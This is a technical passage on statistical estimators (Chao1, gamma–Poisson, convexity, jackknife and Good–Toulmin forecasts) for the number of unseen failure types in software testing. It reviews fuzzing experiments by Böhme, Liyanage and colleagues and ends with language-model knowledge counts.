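The frequency counts support only a lower bound, so any estimate of the total number of failure types depends on an assumption the tester adds. The tester may assume a minimum for the detection probabilities, a formula for how they vary, or a restriction on the shape of the counts. The tester can also estimate how many new types a given number of further runs would reveal, which is an easier problem.

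### A minimum detection probability

Suppose the tester knows that no failure type has a detection probability below some floor p_min. Every unseen type then contributes at least p_min to the missing mass M, so

f_0 ≤ M / p_min

In the example system, with a floor of 0.000001 and a missing mass of 0.0013, there can be at most about 1,300 unseen types. The true number is 209. The missing mass is an estimate, and using the upper end of its 95% interval, 0.0067, raises the limit to 6,700. This limit is loose, but it is finite and valid, which no limit calculated from the log alone can be. Further testing lowers the limit by shrinking the missing mass.

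Lowering the floor tenfold raises the limit tenfold, and setting the floor too high makes the limit wrong. For example, if the tester wrongly assumed that no type had a probability below 0.0001, the limit would be 13 unseen types.

Sometimes the testing method guarantees a minimum detection probability. If every run picks one of a million test cases at random, any failure type that the suite can trigger has a detection probability of at least one in a million. But then the tester could run all million cases and count the failure types. When there are too many inputs to run them all, the minimum is usually too low to be useful. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and with that many inputs, the example system's missing mass could be spread over at most about 24 quadrillion unseen types.

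Testing can refute a floor only if the number of runs is much larger than 1/p_min. If the floor is one in a million, a type at the floor would appear ten times on average in ten million runs, so a handful of singletons would be strong evidence of rarer types. After only 10,000 runs, singletons are not evidence for or against the floor.

A tester who can't justify assuming a minimum detection probability u can instead count only the types that meet it. At most M/u unseen types can have a detection probability of u or more, however many rarer types exist. The example log therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that at most 6,700 unseen types occur at least once in a million runs.

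### How many runs a floor saves

Better use of the counts can improve on the simple limit. Consider an estimate of f_0 that multiplies each count f_k by a weight h_k and adds up the results. On average, a type with expected count λ contributes e^(−λ) · q(λ) to it, where

q(λ) = Σ_k h_k · λ^k / k!

The type's true contribution to the unseen count is e^(−λ), so the estimate is right if q(λ) equals 1 for every type in the system. But q(0) is always 0, so without a floor on λ, q would have to jump to 1 as soon as λ exceeds 0. A floor lets q rise gradually below it, where there are no types, and q then only has to be close to 1 above the floor.

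The limit M/p_min corresponds to the straight line q(λ) = 100λ, which reaches 1 at the example system's floor of λ = 0.01 and then keeps rising. A cubic can do better. The choice q(λ) = 1 − (1 − 100λ)(1 − λ)² never drops below 1 above the floor, and equals 1 for both the tail types and the intermediate types. It gives

f_0 ≤ 102·f_1 − 402·f_2 + 600·f_3

when the counts are exact expected values. For the example system the right-hand side is 209, the correct number. In a real campaign, though, one doubleton more or less changes the result by 402, and its standard error is about 1,300.

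The theory of sample sizes concerns the best compromise between these two problems. Orlitsky and colleagues summarise the main results, which apply to draws that each produce exactly one type, with every probability at least 1/k for a known k. Valiant and Valiant showed in 2011 that a number of draws of the order of

(k / log k) · (1/ε²)

is enough to estimate the number of types to within ε·k, with some fixed probability of success. Wu and Yang later found the best achievable order, (k / log k) · log²(1/ε). They used Chebyshev polynomials, which keep q close to 1 over a whole range of λ without using larger weights than necessary.

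If most of the S types have probabilities close to the floor, k is about S, and estimating S takes roughly S/log S draws. A sample that misses most of the types can therefore still be large enough to estimate their number. For k of one million and ε of 0.1, Wu and Yang's expression gives about 380,000 draws, up to an unspecified constant factor. Counting the types seen could take 2.3 million draws to guarantee the same accuracy.

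However, the allowed error is a fraction of k, not of S. With k at one million, ε = 0.1 permits an error of 100,000 types, so an estimate of zero would be accurate enough for a system with 250 types. Limiting the error to 25 types requires ε = 0.000025, which reduces the saving over plain counting from a factor of six to about 1.3. The unspecified constant could easily cancel a saving that small. The S/log S result is valuable for populations in which most types have probabilities close to the floor, but it offers little to a tester whose floor is a cautious guess far below most of the probabilities.

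### The gamma–Poisson model

A parametric family replaces the unknown mixing distribution with a curve that has a few adjustable parameters. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, with a shape a and a rate b. When a is very large, all types have nearly the same expected count. When a is 1, the expected counts follow an exponential distribution, and values of a below 1 put many types close to zero. If the trigger counts are Poisson, the expected frequency counts are

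E[f_k] = S · (Γ(a + k) / (k! · Γ(a))) · (b/(b + 1))^a · (1/(b + 1))^k

Dividing neighbouring counts removes S and most of the other factors:

E[f_0]/E[f_1] = (b + 1)/a  and  E[f_1]/E[f_2] = 2(b + 1)/(a + 1)

Solving the second equation for b + 1 and putting it into the first gives

E[f_0] = (E[f_1]² / (2 · E[f_2])) · (1 + 1/a)

So the family supplies exactly the factor by which Chao1's unseen count falls short. With a = 1, the true unseen count is twice Chao1's, and with a = 0.1 it is eleven times as large. The tester can estimate a from the singletons, doubletons and types seen three times:

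a = (4·f_2² − 3·f_1·f_3) / (3·f_1·f_3 − 2·f_2²)

This is risky with small counts, because the estimate of f_0 divides by a. The method proposed in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* therefore uses a milder correction. It multiplies Chao1's unseen count by

2 − 2·f_2² / (3·f_1·f_3)

and keeps this factor between 1 and 1.5. Under the gamma model the factor equals 1 + 1/(a + 2) instead of 1 + 1/a, so the result is still a lower bound, though a higher one than Chao1.

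The simulations behind the method show the correction's benefits and drawbacks. Both communities in the table have 1,000 species, and each sample contains 1,000 individuals. In the second community, abundances are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, which is not a gamma distribution.

| | Equal abundances | Mildly unequal abundances |
|---|---|---|
| Species seen | 633 | 572 |
| Average estimate, Chao1 | 1,006 | 858 |
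| Average estimate, gamma–Poisson | 1,025 | 922 |
| Root mean square error, Chao1 | 52 | 149 |
| Root mean square error, gamma–Poisson | 88 | 114 |
| 95% intervals containing 1,000, Chao1 | 94% | 20% |
| 95% intervals containing 1,000, gamma–Poisson | 92% | 84% |

When all types are equally abundant, the correction only adds noise. When abundances are mildly unequal, it removes almost half of the shortfall, and most of its intervals contain the true number of types, though fewer than the nominal 95%.

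The gamma correction does little about a long tail. On the example system's expected counts, the formula for a gives 4.7, which describes types with rather similar frequencies. The full correction raises the estimated total from 56.3 to 59.5, and the milder version raises it to 58.6. The milder version can multiply Chao1's unseen count by at most 1.5, but this system requires a factor of 13.6.

### One data set, several totals

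The visible counts can sometimes rule out the gamma family. If 3·f_1·f_3 exceeds 4·f_2², the estimated shape a is negative, but a gamma distribution's shape must be positive. This happens with Mao and Lindsay's gene data, where a is −0.28. It always happens with the expected counts from a long campaign on a power-law tail.

Passing such a check doesn't determine the total number of species. Corbet's butterflies are a good test because the gamma family has been the standard description of them since Fisher. Fisher's own series is the limit of that family as the shape a goes to zero. The table shows gamma models with four fixed shapes, fitted to the numbers of species caught once, twice and so on up to 15 times. The misfit is the chi-squared statistic, which averages about 13 when a model is correct.

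| Shape a | Misfit | Implied number of species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 840 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,800 |
| 0 (Fisher's series) | 12 | unlimited |

None of these fits is bad enough to reject at the 5% level, and the last three are about equally good. The formula based on the first three counts gives a = 1.4 and a total of 783 species. All five totals come from the same family and the same table of butterflies. Changing the family widens the range of possible totals further, as Link showed by comparing the beta and logit-normal models.

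Each model extends the shape it has at higher values of λ into the region near λ = 0, where the visible counts barely constrain the curve. This may be a fair guess for butterflies, but common and rare failure types can have quite different causes, in which case a good fit to the common ones is no evidence about the rare ones.

### Convex abundance distributions

A shape constraint assumes less than a parametric family. Durot, Huet and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric species richness estimation under convexity constraint*, work with the chance p_k that a randomly chosen type appears exactly k times, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. They assume that these chances decline along a convex curve, so that each step down is no larger than the one before:

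p_0 − p_1 ≥ p_1 − p_2 ≥ p_2 − p_3 ≥ …

By the first inequality, p_0 is at least 2p_1 − p_2. This gives another lower bound on the number of unseen types, 2f_1 − f_2, but an estimate requires an equality.

Durot and colleagues obtain it by writing any convex distribution as a mixture of triangular ones. The narrowest triangle puts all its probability on zero. A species with that distribution could never appear in a sample, so they treat it as absent from the population and exclude it. Without that triangle, p_0 is exactly 2p_1 − p_2, and the total is

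Ŝ = S_obs + 2f_1 − f_2

In a long campaign, this is the second-order jackknife, so the derivation gives a condition under which the jackknife is correct. It also gives a simple standard error, √(6·f_1), and a confidence interval with finite lower and upper limits.

The estimate for the butterflies is 782 species, with a 95% interval of 730 to 834. For the example system it is 61.5 types, with an interval of 44 to 79. The second interval is far below 250 because tail types fall almost entirely within the excluded triangle. A type with λ = 0.01 has a 99% chance of not appearing, and 97% of its weight in the triangular mixture falls on the triangle that the method sets to zero. The assumption was meant to remove types that don't exist, but it also removes most types that are very hard to find.

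Observed counts can test part of this assumption. Durot and colleagues plot the counts for four ecological data sets, including Corbet's, and convex curves fit them well. But the equality that determines the total involves p_0, and the plots start at species seen once, so they cannot test it.

Chao's inequality provides another check on the equality. When there are more than 3.41 singletons per doubleton, 2f_1 − f_2 is smaller than Chao1's unseen count, so the equality can't hold under the sampling model, apart from chance variation. The gene data have 5.7 singletons per doubleton, and the convex estimate of 4,440 genes is well below Chao1's 5,890. In the example system, the ratio is 2.4 after 10,000 runs, so the tester would not detect a problem with this check.

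### New types in the next m runs

The tester can avoid these assumptions by estimating how many new types will appear in the next m runs. A type too rare to appear in the log will probably not appear in those runs either, so it hardly affects the estimate.

As before, let t = m/n, so that the expected number of new types is Σ e^(−λ_i) · (1 − e^(−t·λ_i)). The exponential series turns the factor in brackets into

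t·λ_i − (t·λ_i)²/2! + (t·λ_i)³/3! − …

Multiplying each term by e^(−λ_i) and adding up over all types gives λ_i^k · e^(−λ_i)/k! in every place, and those sums are the expected frequency counts. The result is the Good–Toulmin series:

E[new types] = t·E[f_1] − t²·E[f_2] + t³·E[f_3] − …

For the example system with another 10,000 runs, t is 1 and the series is

13.02 − 5.53 + 1.84 − 0.46 + 0.09 − 0.02 + … = 8.95

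The direct calculation adds 6.98 intermediate types and 1.97 tail types, which also gives 8.95. It uses no estimate of the total and includes only the two types that the tail will probably contribute.

A forecast from one log is much less exact. At t = 1, the series adds 1 for every type seen an odd number of times and subtracts 1 for every type seen an even number of times. Even the 20 common types add noise, although their counts give no information about new types. In February 2026, Eriksson showed how to calculate a prediction interval for the forecast, which had been an open problem. The estimated variance of the error is the forecast plus the sum of t^(2·X_i) over the types seen, and in large samples the error is approximately normal. For the example system, the standard error is 7, almost as large as the forecast. For only 5,000 more runs, the forecast is 5.3 and the standard error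 is 3.0, because t^(2·X_i) removes the noise from common types.

Eriksson also proved that if each run produces one type and t is at most 1, the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Toulmin series is within a factor of two of the best possible. The series has a worst-case error of t(1 + t)·n, and no other method can guarantee less than t·n.

When a test run can trigger several failure types, the forecast is still right on average, but its error grows if types tend to occur together. The extra error is large only when many pairs of types almost always appear together, such as two assertions that the same fault always violates. If the number of types one run can trigger is limited, the factor of two still holds.

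### Beyond doubling

When t exceeds 1, the powers of t grow instead of shrinking. For t = 2, a type seen 50 times has a weight of 2^50, or about 10^15. The series is still correct on average, but the forecast from a single log of the example system would have a magnitude in the trillions or beyond and might well be negative.

Stopping the series early removes these weights but introduces a bias. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that for every cut-off there are distributions on which the shortened series does badly, because most types appear about as often as the last term counted. The direction of this bias usually alternates from one cut-off to the next, so they average over many cut-offs. If L is a random cut-off, the forecast becomes

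−Σ_k (−t)^k · P(L ≥ k) · f_k

The probability P(L ≥ k) falls as k rises, which limits the effect of the growing powers of t. Efron and Thisted's estimator for Shakespeare's vocabulary is of this kind, with a binomial distribution for L. A slightly different binomial has better guarantees. For the example system with t = 2, this second binomial makes L the number of heads in five fair coin tosses, and the weights for f_1 to f_5 are 1.94, −3.25, 4, −3 and 1.

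The table uses the plain series up to t = 1 and this smoothed version for larger t. The standard errors include chance variation in the future runs and assume that types occur independently.

| Further runs | Expected new types | Forecast from expected counts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 12 |
| 90,000 | 28.1 | 21.1 | 113 |

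At 20,000 runs, smoothing has produced a usable forecast from a series that had none. At 90,000, the forecast is nearly all noise.

Orlitsky and colleagues found that the limit on t grows with the logarithm of n. They measure the error as a fraction of t·n, the number of new types that would appear if every further draw produced one. The mean square of this fraction is at most of the order of n^(−1/t), which shrinks as n grows if t is fixed but equals 1/e for any sample size if t is the natural logarithm of n. They also proved that no method can extend the range by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. The natural logarithm is 9.2 for 10,000 runs and only 13.8 for a million.

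Some uses extrapolate far beyond this range. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems and counted each distinct, verified theorem as a species. They extrapolated to 100 times the 600,000 answers, although the natural logarithm of 600,000 is only 13.3, and treated the result as the total number of theorems each model knew.

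At such a distance, smoothing with a fixed number of terms is almost the same as a jackknife. Li and colleagues used six, eight or ten terms. With six, the first two weights are 5.8 and −14.3, compared with 6 and −15 in the sixth-order jackknife. Some of their estimates also contradict each other. For example, their estimates put DeepSeek-V3's knowledge at 241 items with "theorem" in the name, but at only 203 items in a broader category that included those theorems along with lemmas, laws and formulas.

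Eriksson improved on smoothing by using a computer to search for the weights with the smallest guaranteed worst-case error. The search covers all methods whose forecast for two unrelated systems together is the sum of the separate forecasts. The resulting error is at most 34 times the smallest possible for such methods, and under mild conditions the factor approaches two. On real data, the new weights did much better than the old ones when there were many rare species, but no better when there were few.

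### Forecasts from a power law

To look further ahead, the tester has to assume something about the tail again. If it follows a power law with exponent α, the number of types seen grows like n^α. The number of new types is then about

S_obs · ((1 + t)^α − 1)

Eriksson recommends using the singleton share, f_1/S_obs, as the estimate of α. Earlier work had shown that this estimate gives consistent forecasts, but not how quickly their error shrinks. The error shrinks slightly faster than that of a more elaborate method. The range of reliable forecasts now grows like exp(n^(α/2)), much faster than log n.

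When the assumption is true, it greatly improves the forecast. In the earlier example with detection probabilities of 0.25/i², the log of the first 10,000 runs gives a forecast of 880 types after a million runs, close to the true expected number of 886.

The example system has no power-law tail, but a tester could still apply the formula to its log. With 13.0 singletons among 41.0 types, the estimate of α would be 0.32.

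| Total runs | True number of new types | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 28 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | 135 | 136 |
| 10,000,000 | 209 | 327 |

The forecast for a million runs is almost perfect, but only by luck. For ten million runs, it predicts 118 more new types than the system has left. On Eriksson's real data sets, neither the power-law method nor the weighted counts were consistently better, probably because some tails are closer to power laws than others.

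Testing can prove a forecast wrong, which is an advantage over an estimate of the total. The tester can forecast the second half of a campaign from the first half and compare the forecast with the log. A method that fails this test should not be trusted to forecast further ahead. Passing is weaker evidence of reliability, because rare failure types that appear only in later runs would not have shown up.

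### When a decision needs a number

Parametric estimates are useful in practice because a manager who has to budget for repairs can't do much with "at least 56 failure types". Using the lower bound as the estimate also means assuming that all the rare types are equally rare, which is less plausible than most gamma distributions. In the simulations with mildly unequal abundances, the gamma correction came closer to the truth than Chao1, and its intervals contained the true number of types much more often.

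The reply is that the number comes from the assumption. The same log of the example system gives all of these totals:

| Assumption | Number of failure types |
|---|---|
| No type is rarer than 0.0001 | at most 54 |
| Gamma distribution | 59.5 |
| Convex abundance distribution | 61.5 |
| No type is rarer than 0.000001 | at most 1,340 |
| Power-law tail | unlimited |

The true total is 250. Only the floor of 0.000001 is a correct assumption, and it gives a limit more than five times too high. The similarity of the gamma and convex estimates is not evidence that they are accurate, because both rest on assumptions that exclude the part of the system containing most of the failure types.

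The reply is stronger, but it doesn't make parametric models useless. A tester may have evidence for a family from outside the log, such as failure rates measured over many years on earlier releases of the same product, and this can support a claim about the tail that the current campaign can't. Without such evidence, it is sensible to work out the decision under several assumptions that fit the counts. If the repair budget is the same for 840 types as for 1,800, the choice of model doesn't matter. If the budget differs, a narrow interval from one model is no reason to prefer that model's estimate. The budget may also only have to cover the next release. If that period is no longer than the testing so far, the Good–Toulmin estimator can forecast the number of new types without a model of the tail.

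## How the estimators have fared on software and language models

Researchers can run a small program until nothing new appears, then check how accurate the earlier estimates were. The estimators do fairly well on small programs once testing is well advanced, but testing on larger programs usually passes the predicted maximum and keeps finding more.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

In Böhme's mapping of fuzzing to ecology, the program's input space is the forest, each generated input is an animal or a trap, and a monitoring tool identifies the species. The species can be paths, statements or bugs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) adds crashes, race conditions, leaks of sensitive information and deliberately planted faults.

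That paper also answers an objection from 1992. Rushby argued that an engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas a program may do something quite different on the next input. Böhme replies that newer statistical tools don't assume continuity. Richness estimators, for example, require only counts of how often each kind of behaviour appears.

It is harder to answer the objection that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches. Böhme replies that the estimators need no assumptions about how probable or how numerous the behaviours are, which is true of a lower bound but not of an estimate of the total. He also argues that typical programs don't resemble such counterexamples. That is an empirical claim, and his own later work on large programs gives reasons to doubt it.

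Any estimate also covers only the failures that the monitoring tool can detect. A memory checker will report a buffer overflow, but it may miss an attack that gives a user extra privileges.

### Paths in six programs

Böhme added Chao1 to AFL, a widely used fuzzer, treating paths as species. He ran it ten times on each of six open-source programs, for 100 hours per run. The table gives averages over the ten runs. The estimates are approximate because they are the average number of paths divided by the average completeness he reports.

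| Program | Paths after 6 hours | Chao1 estimate at 6 hours | Paths after 48 hours | Paths after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,650 | 2,657 | 2,665 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,340 | 2,547 | 2,623 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 1,210 | 1,356 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 6,672 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,554 | 2,568 |
| wireshark | 427 | 440 | 454 | 456 |

Four programs passed their six-hour estimates within 48 hours. Böhme kept testing libxml2 for 800 hours and found 10,846 paths on average, which also exceeded its estimate. Only ffmpeg's estimate looks too high.

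Estimated completeness sometimes fell as testing went on, as it did in the example system. Between 48 and 100 hours, the fuzzer found about 1,000 more paths in libxml2, but the estimated share of paths found fell from 67% to 66%. For openssl, it fell from 93% to 89%.

Böhme treated each run's estimate at 100 hours as the true number of paths. Earlier estimates came within 10% of that figure after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But the measured error had to reach zero by 100 hours, however many paths there really were. Böhme acknowledges that even the 100-hour values may be far too low.

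A separate week-long run on libjpeg-turbo shows how unstable an estimate can be. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 singletons and 70 doubletons, and the Chao1 estimate was about 6,370. After 24 hours, only 95 singletons and 42 doubletons remained, and the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, nearly 1,000 fewer than the 12-hour estimate and nearly 200 more than the 24-hour estimate.

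Short forecasts were more accurate. From 18 hours onwards, forecasts of up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the number of paths actually found. But for several of the programs, new paths had become so rare by then that a forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate.

### Coverage that doesn't level off

In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues asked how much of a program's code a fuzzer could reach with unlimited time. They first looked for a plateau in coverage data from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. The data came from week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 open-source programs, which took about 117 years of processor time.

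Coverage always seems to level off on an ordinary time axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the time by ten, every program except jsoncpp, a JSON parser, showed no plateau (31 of 32). For 22 programs, the curve was a straight line.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in testing adds about the same number of branches. If the number seen grows like σ · ln n, where n is the amount of testing, and the detection probabilities are fixed, both Chao1 and the first-order jackknife add σ to the number seen. Multiplying n by e adds the same amount, so the campaign reaches their estimates when it is only about 2.7 times as long. The second-order jackknife adds 1.5σ, and the campaign reaches that estimate when it is about 4.5 times as long. While the line stays straight, further testing will exceed each new estimate too.

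Test data can't provide an upper limit, and the static analysis tools that Liyanage and colleagues tried, which examine source code without running it, did not provide a reliable one either. For the font library freetype2, static analysis found 1,512 reachable basic blocks (stretches of code that run from start to finish without branching), but the fuzzer covered 7,204 in a week. For a small program called replace, it found 228, but the fuzzer could reach only 104. No tool can decide in general whether some input reaches a given piece of code, because the same method could then decide whether any program violates its own assertions, which is also impossible.

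### Seven estimators and a known total

Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators with AFL++, a successor to AFL. Three were Chao's formula for incidence data, its bias-corrected version, and the improved version that uses f_3 and f_4. The others were ICE, a modified ICE, and the first- and second-order jackknife.

Researchers needed programs with a known total of reachable basic blocks, so they ran more than 990 testing campaigns on each of five small programs with 63 to 228 basic blocks. Coverage stopped growing before a million inputs, and they took the number of blocks reached by then as the true total.

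All the estimates were too low at first. In two programs, the fuzzer got stuck for a while, and the estimates stayed too low until it made progress again. The estimates became too high when the campaign was between 1% and 10% of the length needed to reach everything. After that, every estimator except the improved Chao formula was within 15% of the true total on average.

The two jackknife estimators had the smallest bias and variance overall, though the ICE estimators did better on one program. The improved Chao formula did worst. This ranking is plausible for programs with so few blocks, because jackknife estimates vary less than the others when the counts are small.

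Nobody knows the true totals for the six larger programs in the study. Liyanage and colleagues ran 30 week-long campaigns on each and recorded average coverage and average estimates at several points. The table compares the one-day estimates with coverage at the end of the week.

| Program | Blocks covered, 1 day | Chao | ICE | First-order jackknife | Second-order jackknife | Blocks covered, 1 week |
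|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 16,241 | 15,362 | 15,428 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 6,629 | 6,439 | 6,551 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 486 | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,254 | 4,004 | 4,046 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,105 | 2,871 | 2,963 | 3,056 |

The seven estimators gave 42 one-day estimates for the six programs. Coverage exceeded 38 of them by the end of the week, and the other four were all for readelf. Liyanage and colleagues call the estimates false peaks, a mountaineering term for apparent summits with higher ground beyond them.

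After one day of testing, all seven estimators indicated that coverage of gif2png and jsoncpp was complete. But six more days of testing reached another 20 blocks in gif2png and 11 in jsoncpp.

Some estimates were much too high. After 15 minutes of testing on jasper, Chao's formula gave 11,213 blocks, while a full week of testing covered only 4,584. For several programs, the improved Chao estimate is lower on average than the ordinary one, even though its formula can't give a lower value for any single log. Small differences between estimators in these data therefore deserve little weight.

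Liyanage and colleagues needed a known total for the larger programs, so they turned the number of hits on each block during a week-long campaign into a fixed probability and simulated new campaigns by sampling from those probabilities. The true total was then the number of blocks found in that week. The estimates were almost uninformative until a simulated campaign was about a tenth of the length needed to reach that total. After that, they were within 3% of it, and the jackknives were again the best.

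Liyanage and colleagues say that if a fuzzer needed 30 days to reach everything, the jackknife estimates would be within 3% of the total after about three days. But a tester on day three doesn't know whether the full campaign would take 30 days or 3,000. The simulation also leaves out every block too rare to appear in the original week.

### From covered code to failure types

These experiments counted covered code rather than failures. Liyanage and colleagues chose code because bugs are scarce, and they cite evidence that fuzzers that cover more code tend to find more bugs. Coverage is therefore a reasonable way to compare fuzzers, but it is a less reliable guide to how well an estimator would count failure types.

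Triggering a failure is often much harder than running the code that contains the fault. A line that divides one number by another may run on every input but fail only when the divisor is zero. If a failure can occur only when a certain block runs, the failure's detection probability can't exceed the block's and may be thousands of times smaller. Failure types may therefore have a longer tail of rare types than blocks do. A typical log also contains far fewer failure types than blocks, so chance affects the estimate more.

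In software inspections, capture–recapture methods estimate the number of faults directly. Several reviewers independently read the same code or document. Each reviewer takes the place of a test run, so f_1 is the number of faults that exactly one reviewer found. With so few reviewers, unequal detection probabilities can cause large errors.

Suppose four reviewers inspect a program with 100 faults. Each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting any of the 50 easy faults and a 10% chance of spotting any of the 50 hard ones. On average they find 66 faults, 22.3 of them seen by one reviewer and 19.7 by two. Chao's formula, with its factor of 3/4, gives 75, and the first-order jackknife gives 83, so both estimates are too low. This example assumes that the reviewers work independently, which real reviewers may not do. If they share training, they may overlook the same faults, which would make the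 estimates even lower. If each looks for a different kind of fault, few faults will turn up twice, and the estimates may be too high.

### When the fuzzer learns

Unequal detection probabilities are one reason for low estimates, and feedback from earlier inputs is another. A greybox fuzzer such as AFL builds on inputs that reached new code, so its detection probabilities change during the campaign. A blackbox fuzzer ignores the results of earlier inputs, so its detection probabilities stay fixed.

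In a paper published in February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, define the resulting adaptive bias as

Γ(n) = [S_G(n + 1) − S_G(n)] − [S_B(n + 1) − S_B(n)]

where S_G and S_B are the numbers of types that greybox and blackbox fuzzing have found. A positive value means that greybox fuzzing is discovering new types faster at that point.

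A fuzzer that uses feedback can suddenly reach new parts of a program. Ten minutes into Böhme's week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, a jump he attributes to adaptive sampling. Many file formats start with a fixed sequence of bytes, for example, and a fuzzer that finds this sequence can keep it in later inputs and reach the code that requires it.

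Feedback can also reduce the number of singletons. Suppose the fuzzer in the example system becomes 100 times as likely to trigger a failure type again after triggering it once, because it keeps mutating the successful input. The unseen types keep their old probabilities. After 10,000 runs, the tester has still seen 41 types on average and missed 209, but most of the rare types in the log have appeared many times. On average, only 1.4 singletons and 0.6 doubletons remain, and the Chao1 estimate computed from expected counts falls from 56 to 42.

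For the system without a tail, Chao1 gave the correct total of 50 when the probabilities were fixed. With this kind of learning, it gives 39, and all of the shortfall comes from the changing probabilities.

Unequal probabilities alone can cause false peaks. Liyanage and colleagues held the probabilities fixed in simulations based on week-long campaigns, and the early estimates still missed the true total. Their experiments don't show how much each cause contributed to the low estimates in real campaigns.

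### The point where f_1 equals f_2

Adaptive bias should shrink as discoveries slow down, but Attanayake and colleagues warn that it may level off or increase again. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Liyanage suggests that the bias has become negligible when the numbers of singletons and doubletons are equal. Liyanage also claims that from this point on, the number of unseen types is at most f_1. Test data shouldn't be able to provide such an upper limit.

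The thesis proves the claim for types with equal probabilities. If every type has the same expected count λ, there are on average λ singletons for every unseen type and 2/λ singletons for every doubleton. When λ = 2, singletons and doubletons are therefore equally common on average, and there are half as many unseen types as singletons. More testing increases λ, so unseen types become even scarcer relative to singletons.

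Attanayake and colleagues report the thesis's hypothesis that the claim also applies to most real programs. When f_1 = f_2, Chao's formula gives f_1/2 unseen types. If the probabilities are unequal, the true number is 1 + c² times as large, where c is the relative spread of λ among the unseen types. The claim therefore holds only if c is at most 1, and the log does not provide an upper limit on c.

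The rule fails for a slightly altered version of the example system. Replacing the 200 tail types with 20 types that each have a detection probability of 0.0000001 brings the total to 70 types. The expected numbers of singletons and doubletons become equal after about 20,100 runs, at about 8 each, but about 24 types are still unseen, three times as many as the rule allows. After 100,000 runs, the expected number of singletons has fallen to 0.2, but about 20 types are still unseen.

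In the original example system, the two counts don't become equal until about two million runs. At that point, there are 54 singletons and 27 unseen types, so the claim is correct. Whether the rule works depends on the tail, which the tester was trying to learn about.

Some programs may take a very long time to reach equal numbers of singletons and doubletons, if they ever do. When coverage grows linearly with the logarithm of campaign length and the probabilities are fixed, there are about twice as many singletons as doubletons, however long the campaign runs. Attanayake and colleagues accept that programs that never reach equality can exist, but say that the usual framework treats them as rare.

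Feedback alone can also make the singleton and doubleton counts equal. In the system without a tail, the hundredfold learning described above leaves about 0.11 expected singletons and 0.11 expected doubletons after 10,000 runs, with 11 types unseen. With a hundred times as many types of each kind, there would be about 11 singletons, 11 doubletons and 1,100 unseen types. Someone applying the test would conclude that feedback no longer mattered, even though feedback had made the counts equal.

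### Two experiments announced in advance

Researchers have published two plans for testing these estimators more rigorously. Both are registered reports, which describe an experiment before anyone runs it, so neither contains results.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to generate large programs whose reachable code is known in advance. They will start from random grammars (sets of rules for forming valid inputs) and convert each into a program that reads such inputs, with loops, branches and procedure calls derived from the grammar. They will also add some code that no input can reach, so that an estimator can't succeed by always reporting 100%.

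The plan is to generate 100 programs averaging 100,000 lines each and run 100 campaigns of at least 24 hours on each one. The experiment will test 12 estimators, and the hypothesis is that the true total will consistently fall within their 90% confidence intervals. That seems optimistic if the generated programs have a long tail of rarely reached code.

The same plan includes a check for 32 real programs whose totals are unknown. A sampling unit here is a period of fuzzing, such as 15 minutes, and changing its length should not change the estimate much. The idea comes from Kuznetsov and colleagues, who applied it in 2024 to estimates of how many planted faults a test suite could detect. They found the estimators unreliable because the results depended on how they defined the sampling unit.

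Passing this check is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, though failing it is a useful warning. If the tester divides the example system's 10,000 runs into ten batches of 1,000 and records only which types appear in each batch, the expected counts are 13.6 singletons and 5.5 doubletons. Chao's formula then gives an estimate of 56.1 types, compared with 56.3 for individual runs. The two estimates are nearly equal, but both are less than a quarter of the true number, 250.

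Attanayake and colleagues plan to run AFL++ with coverage feedback on (greybox) and off (blackbox). If feedback causes the low estimates and stops affecting them when f_1 = f_2, the greybox estimate at that point should match the blackbox one. They will run 30 one-week campaigns on each program, extending them to two weeks if f_1 and f_2 haven't become equal by then. They will also compare the estimates with the true totals for ten generated programs.

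This second comparison is essential because the greybox and blackbox estimates could agree and both be wrong. Turning off feedback keeps each type's probability fixed but doesn't make all types equally probable. Attanayake and colleagues expect the choice of fuzzer to affect mainly the width of the confidence intervals, since both modes can eventually reach the same code. But Chao's bound depends on how probable each type is as well as how many there are, so the two modes could give different estimates even with perfect data.

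### Uses on language models

The language-model studies have mostly counted things other than failures. Li and colleagues counted theorems and also the human diseases that nine models could name. They sent each model 3,000 queries, each asking for 50 diseases. They checked the diseases against a medical database, merging different names for the same disease, and checked the theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites.

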